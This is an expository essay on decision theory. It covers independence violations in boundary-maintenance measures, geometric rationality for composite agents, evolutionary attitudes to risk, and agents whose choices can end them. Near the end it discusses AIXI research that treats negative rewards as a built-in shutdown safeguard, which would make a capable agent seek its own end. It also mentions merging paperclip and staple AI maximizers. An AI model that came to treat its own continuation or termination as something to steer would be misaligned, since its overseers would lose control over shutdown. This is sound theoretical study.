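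The other three vNM axioms hold. The ranking compares lotteries by a single number, infiltration, so it is complete and transitive. With finitely many histories and time steps, infiltration varies continuously with the probabilities. For any lottery ranked between two others, some mixture of those two is therefore equally good, which satisfies the continuity axiom. The lexicographic cell, by contrast, satisfied independence and violated continuity.

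The size of the conflict can depend on how we combine the time steps. Suppose "always 0" and "always 1" continue for many steps. After the first step, the cell's inner state shows which of the two it is in, so the water adds no information and later steps add no infiltration. The infiltration is then 0.01 bits if we average over 100 steps and 1 bit if we take the maximum, and the mixture ranks below its parts in both cases.

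### A leak or a common cause

In the first case, nothing may have passed through the membrane. Suppose a technician has two strains of cell that look the same in every recorded variable. The chemistry of the first strain always moves to state 0 and that of the second to state 1, whatever water the cells are in. She tosses a coin to decide whether to put the first strain in plain water or the second in acid. Anyone who learns whether the water is acidic can then predict the inner state perfectly, so infiltration is 1 bit even though both membranes are sealed.

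The toss is a common cause of the water and the inner state, and the formula counts the resulting correlation as leakage. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) rejects mutual information as a general measure of causal strength because it can be positive between two variables when neither acts on the other.

A cell with a real hole in its membrane can produce the same numbers. If acid always gets in, the inner state copies the water, so infiltration is zero in a dish that never changes and 1 bit for a coin toss between a plain dish and an acidic one, even though the hole is present in both cases. Infiltration can't distinguish the leaky cell from the sealed strains because the distribution over histories is the same for both.

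Critch can partly answer this, because his states are complete, so whatever makes the two strains differ must be part of the state of the world. If it is in the viscera, the formula already takes it into account, and infiltration drops to zero. If it is in the environment, the environment does act on the inner state. With complete states and one known transition mechanism, positive infiltration therefore indicates a real influence. Common causes can produce positive infiltration without such an influence when a model omits something, as any measurable model must, or when the lotteries differ in their mechanism as well as in their starting state.

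One writer on an alignment forum came to distrust the measure for a related reason. The writer had proposed testing it in Lenia, a simulated world in which some patterns, called gliders, travel around and survive disturbances. The test would compare infiltration and exfiltration around robust gliders with those around random debris. But both quantities depend on the chosen distribution over histories. If the distribution contains only a glider crossing an empty world, many arbitrary divisions of that world will also have low leakage. Adding bullets and other patterns removes these accidental boundaries, but someone then has to decide which encounters to include.

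The writer concluded that the distribution should come from stable mechanisms in the world, such as a gun that fires bullets in random directions. It would be better to start with a causal model and test the boundary by interventions, as in the method for finding agents in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). The writer granted that a single correct distribution over complete histories would make this unnecessary, since it would already contain everything that happens to the glider. No experiment supports the argument, but the technician's two strains show that the worry is reasonable.

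### Testing a membrane by intervening

*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) defines a test of this kind. An experimenter tosses a fair coin to decide whether to flip one variable or leave it as it is. The score is the mutual information between the toss and the response. A common cause can't raise the score, because the toss is independent of everything else.

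If we flip the water around the technician's cells, their inner states don't change, so they score 0 bits. The cell with a hole scores 1 bit, even in a dish that would otherwise have stayed plain. In both examples the score is the same for one dish as for a toss between the two, so the first violation of independence disappears.

The second violation is harder to remove. LuValle and colleagues note that the score is zero when a second, independent coin decides whether the response copies or inverts the experimenter's toss. But if we could run each trial twice with the second coin fixed, flipping the water would change the inner state every time. So a toss between copying and inverting leaks 1 bit if we treat the second coin as a known circumstance, and none if we treat it as noise.

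Janzing and colleagues instead measure influence by cutting an arrow in a causal diagram. They replace what the arrow carries with a random draw that has the same overall frequencies, then compare the probabilities before and after. In their example, a vaccine is given to the same number of people as before, but at random rather than according to who asked for it. When a second coin decides whether the first is copied or inverted, this measure gives 1 bit if the diagram includes the second coin and 0 if it doesn't. *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022) adapts the idea to processes that change over time, such as those in a cell.

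Arrow-cutting still assigns zero to a hole if the dish always contains plain water, because any random draw from that dish is also plain water. Janzing and colleagues intend this result. They distinguish the influence a variable actually has from its potential influence, the most it could have if its values varied freely, and prefer the first partly because data on rare values are scarce. For a cell, potential influence seems the better measure of whether the boundary is intact, because a hole is a break in the boundary even if no acid has reached it.

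*Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) uses interventions to find which features of the world an agent's actions can affect. This method assumes that the causal structure stays the same during the interventions and that every real influence detectably changes the probabilities. A membrane that randomly copies or inverts its input violates the second assumption. A causal measure also does not indicate whether an influence is harmful. LuValle and colleagues construct controllers that have identical information scores, even though one succeeds at its task and another fails.

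### Making the mechanism the outcome

One possible response to the remaining conflict is to change what the cell ranks. An outcome would then be a transition mechanism, or the part of it that governs the membrane, rather than a history. The mechanism's leakage is its score from the fair-coin intervention, and its utility is minus that score. A sealed membrane has a utility of 0, and a copying or inverting membrane has a utility of −1.

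A lottery over mechanisms now has an ordinary expected utility, so all four axioms hold. For example, an even chance of a sealed membrane or a copying one has an expected utility of −0.5. An even chance of a copying membrane or an inverting one has an expected utility of −1, the same as getting either one for certain.

But an averaged mechanism, a membrane that randomly copies or inverts at each step, has no leakage, because the inner state is random regardless of the water. Its utility is therefore 0. An even chance of getting a membrane that always copies or one that always inverts has an expected utility of −1, so the cell must rank the averaged mechanism higher. If it treated the two as the same, it would have to value the same thing at both 0 and −1.

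Over one step, both options give every history the same probability, so a cell that prefers one option cares about something that isn't in the histories. Over two steps, the probabilities can differ. If one toss fixes the mechanism permanently, the inner state matches the water both times or neither time. If the averaged mechanism operates, there is a one-half probability that the inner state matches the water exactly once.

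Is it reasonable to care about a mechanism once we know everything that happened? Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, discuss a driver who gets home safely and finds a wheel so loose that it could have come off on the motorway. The usual view is that the risk no longer matters. They use the name Chance Neutrality for the general principle that once we know whether something happened, its earlier chance should make no difference to us. They prove that this principle, together with the requirement that beliefs match known objective chances and some standard axioms, implies the linearity of expected utility.

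Stefánsson and Bradley accept the requirement about beliefs but deny that rationality demands linearity, so they reject Chance Neutrality as a rational requirement. Their examples include a mountaineer who doesn't want to die but thinks a climb worthless without some danger, and a son who doesn't want his father's spare watch but minds if his sibling gets it without a coin toss. A cell that minds a hole in its boundary even when nothing came through it is in the same position as a driver who still minds about the wheel.

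Their solution is to include objective probability distributions in the outcomes, so that an outcome specifies both what happened and what the chances were. They argue that this is a principled way to redescribe outcomes and doesn't make decision theory trivial. For the membrane, limiting how a cell may rank the mechanisms still requires an additional premise, such as one that ties utility to leakage.

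The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is inclined to keep the expected-utility rule and constrain the utility function, though he allows that revising the rule may be more convenient for some applications. Keeping the rule looks practical for membranes, because a cell can't change the whole world's transition mechanism, only the condition of its membrane, which is part of the world's state. If we know the mechanism, we can calculate how much each membrane condition would let through and add up these amounts along a history. This gives each history a number, so the theorem applies to lotteries over histories. The outcomes need to include mechanisms only if the cell is unsure what the mechanism is.

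### Utilities that hold only nearby

A theorist who wants to keep the original infiltration ranking can give up the single utility function instead. Machina shows that much of expected-utility theory survives without independence under three conditions. The ranking must be complete, transitive and smooth, meaning that some differentiable function G of the probabilities represents it. For a lottery q close to a lottery p,

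G(q) − G(p) ≈ Σ u(x; p)[q(x) − p(x)],

with an error that becomes negligible compared with the distance between p and q as q approaches p. The function u(x; p) is the local utility function at p. For very small changes to p, the agent chooses as an expected-utility maximizer with those utilities would. If it starts from a different lottery, its local utilities may be different.

For infiltration in the one-step example, G is minus the mutual information. Apart from an added constant, the local utility of a history is log₂ of the probability its pair of water and inner state would have if the two were independent, divided by the pair's actual probability. If a leaky membrane has an 11% error rate, each history in which the inner state matches the water has a utility of about −0.83, and each in which it doesn't has a utility of about 2.18. Raising the error rate to 12% should therefore reduce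 infiltration by 0.01 × 3.01, or about 0.03 bits, which matches the actual reduction.

Raising the error rate to 89% leaves infiltration unchanged, although we would predict a fall of more than 2 bits from the same utilities. At 89% the two utilities are swapped, so the cell now favors matches. The value of a history to this cell depends on how common such histories already are.

Machina developed the theory for gambles over money, where local utilities are informative. An agent always prefers more money if every local utility function increases with wealth, and it avoids any added spread in its winnings if they are all concave. He also shows that one assumption about how the functions change explains several violations of independence, including the Allais paradox.

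The approach fails for infiltration at zero, where a self-maintaining agent would want to be. Mixing a 1% chance of "always 1" into "always 0" produces about 0.08 bits of infiltration, eight times the probability. A 0.1% chance produces about 0.011 bits, eleven times the probability, and the ratio grows without limit as the chance shrinks. The ranking therefore isn't smooth at "always 0", so this lottery has no finite local utilities.

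### Does breaking independence cost the cell anything?

The usual argument that an agent should satisfy independence is a money pump. Suppose the cell maximizes expected food minus 10 units for each bit of infiltration. An experimenter will toss a coin. On heads, the water and the inner state will both be 0. On tails, they will both be 1, and the cell will also get 1 unit of food. The cell values this gamble at 0.5 − 10, or −9.5.

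The experimenter offers to make both 0 on tails as well, without the food, for a fee of 0.1 units. Infiltration would then be zero, so the cell pays. The coin lands tails. The experimenter now offers to restore the original arrangement for tails for another 0.1 units. Nothing is uncertain now, so infiltration is zero either way, and the cell pays again to get its food. It ends up with what it would have had without trading, minus 0.2 units. If the coin had landed heads, the cell would have lost 0.1 units for nothing.

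*On The Independence Axiom* traces the general argument to a 1988 result by Peter Hammond. An agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and if its choice at each point depends only on what is still possible. The second condition is called consequentialism, which is distinct from the ethical theory of that name. The pump works because the cell satisfies consequentialism but abandons its plan.

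The essay describes two ways the cell can avoid buying the food back. A resolute chooser, a term from the philosopher Edward McClennen, picks the best overall plan and sticks to it, so a resolute cell pays the first fee and refuses the second trade. A sophisticated chooser plans around what it predicts it will do later. A sophisticated cell foresees that it would buy the food back, so it refuses to pay the first fee. It loses nothing to the experimenter but keeps the arrangement it values at −9.5, while the resolute cell gets one it values at −0.1.

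Machina also denies that agents who violate independence must "make book" against themselves. If their local utilities increase with wealth, they never choose a lottery that is plainly worse than another on offer, and transitivity prevents them from reaching one through a series of choices. This argument seems to assume that they keep ranking overall lotteries by the same formula, as a resolute chooser does, so it doesn't apply to a cell that evaluates its remaining options afresh after the coin lands.

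The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a broader criticism. He went through the theorems usually cited as "coherence theorems", including those of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage. He found that none of them states that an agent who can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose a strategy worse than another available one. People often claim that the theorems prove this, especially in writing on AI safety. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about exploitation. Money-pump arguments are, but they rest on substantive assumptions about how agents choose over time, which may be false.

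His main example concerns completeness. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and adding or removing a dollar doesn't create one. They might swap the egg for the album, then the album for the egg minus a dollar, and so lose a dollar. But they don't have to make both trades, and they can avoid every such loss by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Thornley adds that the money pumps for the other axioms in Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book all assume completeness, so an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid those too.

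That defence doesn't apply to the cell in the example, because the cell's ranking has no gaps. Thornley's general point still applies, since the money pump depends on consequentialism, which a resolute cell violates. Violating independence therefore doesn't by itself make the cell irrational.

The resolute cell's behavior is still strange. After the coin lands tails, it refuses to trade 0.1 units of food for 1 unit, even though refusing makes no membrane safer. It refuses in order to prevent a correlation between what happens on tails and what would have happened on heads. A cell that minimizes causal leakage doesn't have this problem. Neither of the experimenter's offers opens or closes a hole, so this cell refuses the first offer and keeps whatever food the coin brings.

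## Agents made of parts, and lineages made of agents

Each example so far involved a single cell with one ranking and one membrane to maintain. But many cells belong to bodies that maintain their own boundaries, and every cell belongs to a lineage that can outlast it. Whether the vNM axioms hold depends partly on whether we treat the cell, the body, or the lineage as the agent.

### A fair coin between two parts

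Suppose an agent consists of parts with their own interests, as a couple consists of two people. Scott Garrabrant, who developed Cartesian frames, has proposed a rule for such agents that he calls geometric rationality. Each part has its own utility function, with values between 0 and 1. The agent works out each part's expected utility from a lottery and then takes the geometric mean of the results. For two equally important parts, the score of a lottery p is

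G(p) = √(E₁(p) × E₂(p)),

where E₁(p) and E₂(p) are the two expected utilities. An agent with only one part is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer.

Suppose one outcome gives the parts utilities of (1, 0) and another gives them (0, 1). Each outcome scores 0, because one of the two factors is 0. A fair coin toss between them gives each part an expected utility of 0.5, so the toss scores 0.5. The agent strictly prefers the coin toss to getting either outcome for certain. An expected-utility maximizer never has this preference, because the toss's expected utility is the average of the two outcomes' utilities, which can't exceed the higher one.

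The independence axiom fails. The two outcomes tie at 0, so an even chance of each should also score 0, but it scores 0.5. The other three axioms hold, as they did for the infiltration ranking.

Garrabrant defends the violation with a story about a married couple, Alice and Bob, whom he treats as one agent. Alice wants to move to Atlanta and Bob to Boston, and Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston. Then Bob hears that he has an 80% chance of a job in California. He would like California far more than either city, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but the following fit his story if California is worth 0.4 to Alice and 1 to Bob.

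| Plan | Alice | Bob | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.245 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.400 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.601 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.593 |

The chance of California reverses the couple's preference between Atlanta and Boston, which independence forbids. Garrabrant thinks this is fair, because Bob already does very well in the 80% of cases in which he gets the job, so Alice should have her way in the rest. If the job falls through, they stick to Atlanta and refuse to pay for a switch to Boston, so they lose nothing to a money pump. Garrabrant thinks a single person can reasonably treat their own competing desires in the same way.

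Some commenters doubted that this is a preference at all. One pointed out that Bob could promise to compensate Alice if they ended up in Boston, which might suit both of them better. Garrabrant agreed that the couple should maximize a sum of utilities if they can transfer utility at a fixed rate, but he had assumed that they can't. The same commenter also cited a theorem John Harsanyi proved in the 1950s. If a group and its members all satisfy the vNM axioms, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. Under such a sum, the coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is never better than both outcomes. A composite agent that meets these conditions therefore can't care how expected utility is divided among its parts, except through their fixed weights.

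The commenter concluded that the couple has a decision procedure rather than preferences. Garrabrant asked why Bob should be able to have preferences if the couple can't. The question is harder to dismiss for an animal, which, like the couple, is made of living parts.

Another commenter recalled an older example of two AI systems. One wants to turn at least 60% of the accessible universe into paperclips, and the other wants to do the same with staples. If they merged into a system that maximized the sum of their utilities, it would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed, so the system with the less promising goal would refuse to merge. A third commenter suggested that they pool their resources, toss a coin they both trust, and build a system with the winner's goal. That successor would be an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, and only the strict preference for tossing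 the coin violates independence.

### Can extra facts restore the axiom?

One reply to Garrabrant was that the couple's choices need no new theory. Outcomes can include whether Bob got the job offer, and the couple's utility function can rank Atlanta above Boston when he didn't. The couple then maximizes expected utility over these more detailed outcomes.

This works for the choice in the story, but not when the chance of an offer changes. With the utilities in the table, the couple's fallback is Atlanta if the chance is above 5/9 (about 56%) and Boston if it is lower. But if outcomes record only whether the offer came, "Atlanta without the offer" and "Boston without the offer" have fixed utilities, so the couple would have to choose the same fallback at every chance below 100%.

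Recording the result of the coin toss doesn't help with the outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 1) either. The agent can follow the coin by taking the first outcome on heads and the second on tails, or the reverse. It can ignore the coin by always taking the first outcome or always taking the second. It strictly prefers each way of following the coin to each way of ignoring it. But there are only four detailed outcomes (either outcome, with heads or tails), and each appears once in each pair of plans. The expected utilities of the two plans that follow the coin must therefore add up to the same total as those of the two plans that ignore it. The agent's preferences require the first total to be higher, so no utility function over these four outcomes represents the agent.

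The reply does work if an outcome also includes the chance each part had. Stefánsson and Bradley offered this solution for the son who minds losing a watch only if there was no coin toss. The composite agent then satisfies the axioms, but only because its outcomes now include chances.

### A part with nothing

An option scores 0 if it gives any part an expected utility of 0, however well the other parts do. Suppose a body ranks its options by this score, and a cell's death counts as 0 for that cell. The body would then never strictly prefer an option in which one of its cells is certain to die. This looks like a protected boundary, although neither Garrabrant nor those who replied to his argument against independence make the connection.

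The protection is weak because it covers only losses that are certain. An option that gives one cell an expected utility of 0.01 and another cell 1 scores 0.1, so it beats an option that gives both cells 0.05, even if 0.01 means a 99% chance of death. And if one cell is going to die whatever the body does, every option scores 0, so the body has no reason to save the rest.

The rule also depends on where the zero is on each part's utility scale, which the expected-utility theorem leaves arbitrary. If we add 1 to each of Alice's utilities and halve the results, none of her own choices change, but the couple's fallback becomes Boston, with or without the chance of California.

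### One coin for a whole lineage

A lineage has many members instead of many parts, and natural selection ranks the types of cell. One type ranks above another if its descendants eventually outnumber the other's. Suppose each cell lives for one season, reproduces and dies. A safe habit gives 1.5 offspring per cell, or three for every two cells. A risky habit gives each cell 4 offspring or none, with equal probability, for an average of 2.

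If each cell has its own coin, a large lineage with the risky habit roughly doubles every season. After ten seasons it is about 1,024 times its original size, compared with about 58 times for the safe habit. (A lineage that starts with one risky cell has a 54% chance of dying out, but for a lineage that starts with 100 the chance is negligible.)

If a single coin determines the outcome for all the cells, the risky lineage has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of lasting ten seasons. If it does last, it will be more than a million times its original size, so its expected size is 1,024 times the original, the same as with many coins. But with one coin the lineage almost surely dies out. In *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, Okasha (2011) gives a harsh winter as a standard example of a shared risk, and predation as one that may well be independent. Economists call shared risk aggregate and independent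 risk idiosyncratic.

Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, used this distinction to work out which attitude to risk is favored by natural selection. In a fixed environment, selection favors the type with the most expected offspring. If an amount of food x leads to ψ(x) expected offspring, that type chooses the food lottery with the highest expected value of ψ. It therefore maximizes expected utility, with ψ as its utility function.

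In a varying environment, a lineage's size after many seasons is its original size multiplied by one growth factor per season. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so by the law of large numbers the long-run growth rate approaches the average logarithm of the factors:

Σ πₛ ln rₛ,

where πₛ is the probability of environment s and rₛ is the average number of offspring per cell in that environment. Independent risks affect only the averages rₛ, while shared risks vary the factor from season to season. Since the logarithm is concave, shared variation lowers the growth rate.

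The simplest form of the derivation assumes that offspring inherit their parent's type exactly, that generations don't overlap, that environments are independent from season to season, and that nothing limits population size. Robson also allowed for small populations by considering only those that avoid extinction.

The winning type can make choices that seem perverse for an individual. It prefers a lottery that gives 4 offspring or none on its own coin flip to one that gives 5 or none on a shared coin flip, although the second gives it at least as good a chance of reaching any given number of offspring. Economists say that the second lottery first-order stochastically dominates the first. Robson's general result is that the winning type may choose a dominated lottery.

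### Why a lineage benefits from private coins

Robson's criterion has the same form as Garrabrant's rule, with environments in place of parts. Both take an ordinary average and then a geometric mean. One example Robson later discussed has the same numbers. Winters are snowy or clear with equal probability. In the extreme case, white animals survive only snowy winters and dark ones only clear winters, so a type that always produces the same color eventually dies out. If each animal has an even chance of turning white, half of a large population survives every winter.

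Randomizing can also help when one of the pure types would survive. Suppose each cell takes the risky habit with 20% probability, while a shared coin still decides how the risky cells do. On average, the cells have 2 offspring in a good season and 1.2 in a bad one. The geometric mean is √2.4, or about 1.55, compared with 1.5 for the safe habit. After 100 seasons with equal numbers of good and bad ones, the mixed type has about 25 times as many descendants as the safe type. But the risky habit on its own is worse than the safe one, so independence requires every mixture of the two to be worse than the safe habit.

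Each member of the lineage has to make the 20% choice independently. If the whole lineage took the risky habit together in 20% of seasons, it would have a 10% chance of extinction each season.

The cells don't need to choose at random if they differ from birth. Heller and Nehama, in *Evolutionary foundation for heterogeneity in risk aversion*, show that a population of individuals with different attitudes to risk can make the choices that maximize long-run growth. The least risk-averse value a shared gamble at its ordinary mean, and the most risk-averse value it at its harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal). An even chance of 4 or 0 is therefore worth 2 to the least risk-averse and 0 to the most risk-averse, so when the alternative is a sure 1.5, the former gamble and the latter don't.

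### Rates, ages and disasters

Robatto and Szentes later found that the difference between shared and independent risk can disappear when a population grows continuously. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, explain that this finding doesn't conflict with the earlier result, because both compare the same risk but with different riskless alternatives.

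Suppose a lineage's size is multiplied by 4 in good seasons and by 1 in bad ones, with equal probability. In the long run it doubles each season, which is worse than growing steadily by the average factor, 2.5. But the continuous growth rate is ln 4, or about 1.39, in a good season and 0 in a bad one. The average of these rates is ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the rate at which a population doubles each season, so the shared risk does no harm compared with growing steadily at the average rate. If independent risks also concern the rate at which individuals reproduce, and age makes no difference, selection favors the same attitude to shared and independent risks.

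Age usually makes a difference. Robson and Samuelson show that a delay between birth and first reproduction brings back the penalty for shared risk, because the delay works much like the gap between generations in Robson's model. But when shared changes are rare, variation in fertility at young ages raises long-run growth relative to the average, while variation at old ages lowers it. Variation in mortality raises growth at any age.

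*On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (2017) separates environmental changes that alter birth and death rates from natural disasters that cut the population at once. Under the first kind of change, evolution favors expected-utility maximizers who treat shared and independent risk alike. Preferences about disaster risk can't be represented by an expected utility, and they make individuals less tolerant of shared risk. For self-maintaining agents, Robson's original result therefore holds for an event that ruptures many membranes at once, but not for every bad season.

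People also seem slightly more cautious when they share a risk. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) describes an experiment by Oprea and Robalino in which subjects stacked up to 50 boxes before a laser fired at a random height. They earned money for each box if the laser missed the stack, and nothing if it hit. Subjects stacked 19.5 boxes on average when they played alone, but fewer when the same laser also decided the earnings of 30 other people, even when their choices had no effect on the others. The extra caution disappeared when the payoffs moved in opposite directions.

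The effect is statistically significant but small, and 30 people's earnings in a laboratory hardly affect a lineage. Robson and Robalino suggest that people may also apply a rule of thumb that evolved for large groups to small ones. The experiment can't show that the caution evolved for this reason, but its result conflicts with the usual assumption that people care only about the probabilities of their own payoffs.

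### Which unit satisfies the axioms?

Sinn claims to prove that selection favors expected-utility maximization with a logarithmic utility function, while Robson concludes that it can favor violations of expected-utility theory. Both can be right if they rank different things. If the outcomes are the lineage's growth factors, r, then Robson's criterion is the expected value of ln r, which satisfies all four axioms as long as r is never 0. Tossing private coins changes the growth factor in each environment, so for the lineage, the 20% type isn't a lottery between the safe and risky types. The violation appears only when we rank the lotteries that individual cells face.

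Abramowitz (2025), in *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria*, takes a similar approach to money. For example, a bet might add 50% to the stake or remove 40%, with equal probability. Someone who makes many such bets side by side gains about 5% overall, but someone who keeps reinvesting the same money typically loses 10% every two rounds. If players want the fastest long-run growth when gains multiply, their utility is the logarithm of their capital, and ordinary game theory applies again, provided their capital stays above zero.

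An individual cell can also satisfy the axioms if its outcomes include how well other cells do. Robson and Robalino describe a result by Curry in which the winning type maximizes its offspring relative to the average of the rest of the population. When 20% of cells take the risky habit, that average is 2 in good seasons and 1.2 in bad ones. The risky habit then has an expected relative score of half of 4/2, or 1. The safe habit scores half of 1.5/2 plus half of 1.5/1.2, which is also 1. Each cell is therefore indifferent between the two habits, even though the lineage does strictly better when its members divide between them.

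Okasha interprets similar arithmetic as support for theories that replace probabilities with other weights. He describes John McNamara's result that the winning type maximizes its own average offspring when each environment's probability is divided by the population's average offspring there. In the example, the weights are 37.5% for good seasons and 62.5% for bad ones, and both habits again tie, at 1.5 offspring. The cell's choices are the same whether we describe it as distorting the probabilities or as caring about relative success. Okasha also cites experiments in which rats violated independence much as people do. This is weaker support, because Robson's model predicts violations for shared risks, and the risk a rat faces in an experiment usually affects only that rat.

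Garrabrant's composite agent is harder to reconcile with the theorem. Each of its parts can satisfy the axioms, but the whole doesn't unless it maximizes a weighted sum or treats chances as outcomes. He has described his rule as a way to choose when unsure which part one is. But a couple doesn't become Alice or Bob at random in the way that a lineage meets different environments by chance.

When a shared disaster can kill every member, even the lineage violates the continuity axiom, as did the cell that never traded its membrane. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so a type with any chance of complete extinction in each season, however small, ranks below every type with no such chance.

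The two feeding sites illustrate the difference between a cell and its lineage. Suppose a cell leaves offspring in proportion to its food, and a ruptured cell leaves none. If each cell at the rich site has an independent 0.5% risk of rupture, selection favors cells that always feed there, because their expected offspring are in proportion to 9.95, compared with 5 at the safe site. If all the cells at the rich site rupture together, a lineage that always feeds there eventually dies out. In that case, the fastest-growing type sends 99% of its cells to the rich site and 1% to the safe one.

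## Choices that can change or end the chooser

The expected-utility theorem assumes a single ranking that stays the same whatever the outcome, which is reasonable for a traveller choosing between Paris and Rome. A biologist who ranks lineages can also keep the same ranking whether a particular cell lives or dies, because a lineage can outlast any one of its cells. But a cell that ranks its own options may rupture at the rich site and no longer have a ranking, or it may absorb a chemical there that changes its preferences.

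Choices that can change or end the agent raise three questions. Can death be an outcome if nobody is left to receive it? If an act changes the agent's ranking, do we judge the act by the old ranking or the new one? And can an outcome include the procedure by which the agent decides? Most of the formal work on these questions comes from the theory of artificial agents, where the agent's own program can be part of the world it acts on.

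### Death as an outcome

An agent ranks lotteries before chance settles them, so it needs to exist only when it ranks them. People who write wills rank outcomes they won't be alive to see. Similarly, a cell can rank "rupture" below "5 units of food" even though it wouldn't survive rupturing.

However, the list of outcomes can depend on who draws it up. In much of machine learning, a terminal state only ends an episode, and the experimenter then resets the agent and its environment. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) use the term for a state with no continuation in the agent's own model of the world. They add that such a state is terminal only relative to the agent, since someone else may be able to restore the agent's parts. A biologist who can patch ruptured membranes would therefore list histories that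 continue after a cell ruptures, while a list based on the cell's own model would end those histories at the rupture.

Expected-utility theory can handle histories that end in the agent's death, as long as each history has a utility. Problems arise when a modeller assigns rewards only to the steps where the agent is alive and overlooks that this also sets a value for being dead.

### Subtracting two from every reward

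Suppose a cell gets a reward of 1 for each step it lives, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10% (a discount factor of 0.9). A life that never ends is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. Death is an absorbing state, which means the cell never leaves it, and it brings no rewards. Dying at once is therefore worth 0, so the cell avoids death.

If we subtract 2 from the reward for each living step, the reward becomes −1 and an endless life is worth −10. Dying at once is still worth 0, so the cell chooses to die, even though adding a constant to a utility function should not change any choice.

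| Life | Original rewards | 2 less for each living step | 2 less for every step, living or dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies at once | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Lives five steps | 4.1 | −4.1 | −15.9 |
| Never dies | 10 | −10 | −10 |

The theorem lets us add the same constant to the utility of every outcome. The outcomes here are whole lives, so subtracting 2 from each living step lowers the utility of a long life more than that of a short one. With these numbers, this subtraction multiplies the utility of every life by −1, which reverses the ranking.

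The puzzle is resolved if we also give death a reward at each step, originally 0, and lower both this reward and the reward for living by 2. Dying at once is then worth −20, every possible life is worth exactly 20 less than before, and the cell avoids death again. Its choices depend on the difference between the reward for a living step and the reward for a dead one. This difference is 1 in the first and last columns and −1 in the middle one, so the middle column describes a different cell, for which death is better than living.

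Negative rewards don't make an agent seek death by themselves. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, sets the reward at each step to the logarithm of the probability of surviving that step. This is never positive: a 99% chance earns about −0.01 and a 50% chance about −0.69. The agent still tries to survive, because Yoshida adds up the rewards over a fixed number of steps, and dying early doesn't cancel the later costs. (The sum is a lower bound on the logarithm of the overall survival probability, and maximizing it can favor steadier odds. A route whose survival chance is equally likely to be 100% or 25% gives 62.5% overall, but it scores below a route with a certain 55%.)

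### Missing probability as a chance of death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found the same reversal in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that no computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected discounted reward.

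Some of those programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can sort out which ones do. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its next percept (an observation together with a reward) can therefore add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's probability of dying at that step:

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a),

where h is the history so far, a is the next action, and ν(e | h, a) is the probability that environment ν produces percept e. If three possible percepts have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, the chance of death is 5%. An agent without a next percept can take no further actions, because it is defined as a rule that turns histories ending in a percept into actions.

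An agent of this kind provably values every plan exactly as if the missing probability were the chance of entering an absorbing state with reward 0. We can assign the missing probability to a "death percept" that has reward 0 and repeats forever. Every term this adds to the expected total contains a reward of 0, so the total doesn't change. The model therefore gives death a value of 0 even if nobody specifies one.

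An agent that knows its environment and has nonnegative rewards therefore never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all its rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever there is one. (The proofs exclude situations in which every action is worth 0.) Shifting rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 makes death the best possible result instead of the worst. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safeguard, since an agent with negative rewards would end itself once it became capable enough to do so. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be a hazard.

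This interpretation is consistent with expected-utility theory. With the death percept included, the probabilities add up to 1, and the agent maximizes an ordinary average over histories, some of which end in death. The reversal comes from the fixed reward of 0, which the axioms don't require.

### What survivors learn

Death also distorts what the agent can learn. Suppose a cell thinks that its pond is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10% risk of death at each step. A cell in a risky pond has about a 35% chance of surviving ten steps. If it survives, the probability it assigns to the pond being risky falls from 50% to 0.35/1.35, or about 26%. If it survives fifty steps, that probability falls to about 0.5%.

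The cell is right to treat its survival as evidence that the pond is safe, since survival is more likely in a safe pond. But only its own death could show it that the pond is dangerous. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimate of the risk of death tends to zero along any history it survives, whatever the true risk. They also describe an agent that could jump off a cliff but never does. It can keep believing that the jump would kill it, because walking along the safe path gives no evidence about jumping.

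An observer watching a thousand cells in a risky pond can judge the risk better than a single cell can, because the observer can count the deaths, about 650 after ten steps. The observer and a surviving cell may therefore come to rank the cell's options differently, even if they started with the same utility function and beliefs.

### Missing probability as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. It might mean only that some of the agent's hypotheses don't predict what happens next. On this interpretation, the history continues but the agent has no idea how. The missing probability could belong to any continuation, so the agent has a set of possible probability distributions. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate plans with the Choquet integral,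 a generalized average for probabilities that don't add up properly. Here it equals the lowest expected utility over that set.

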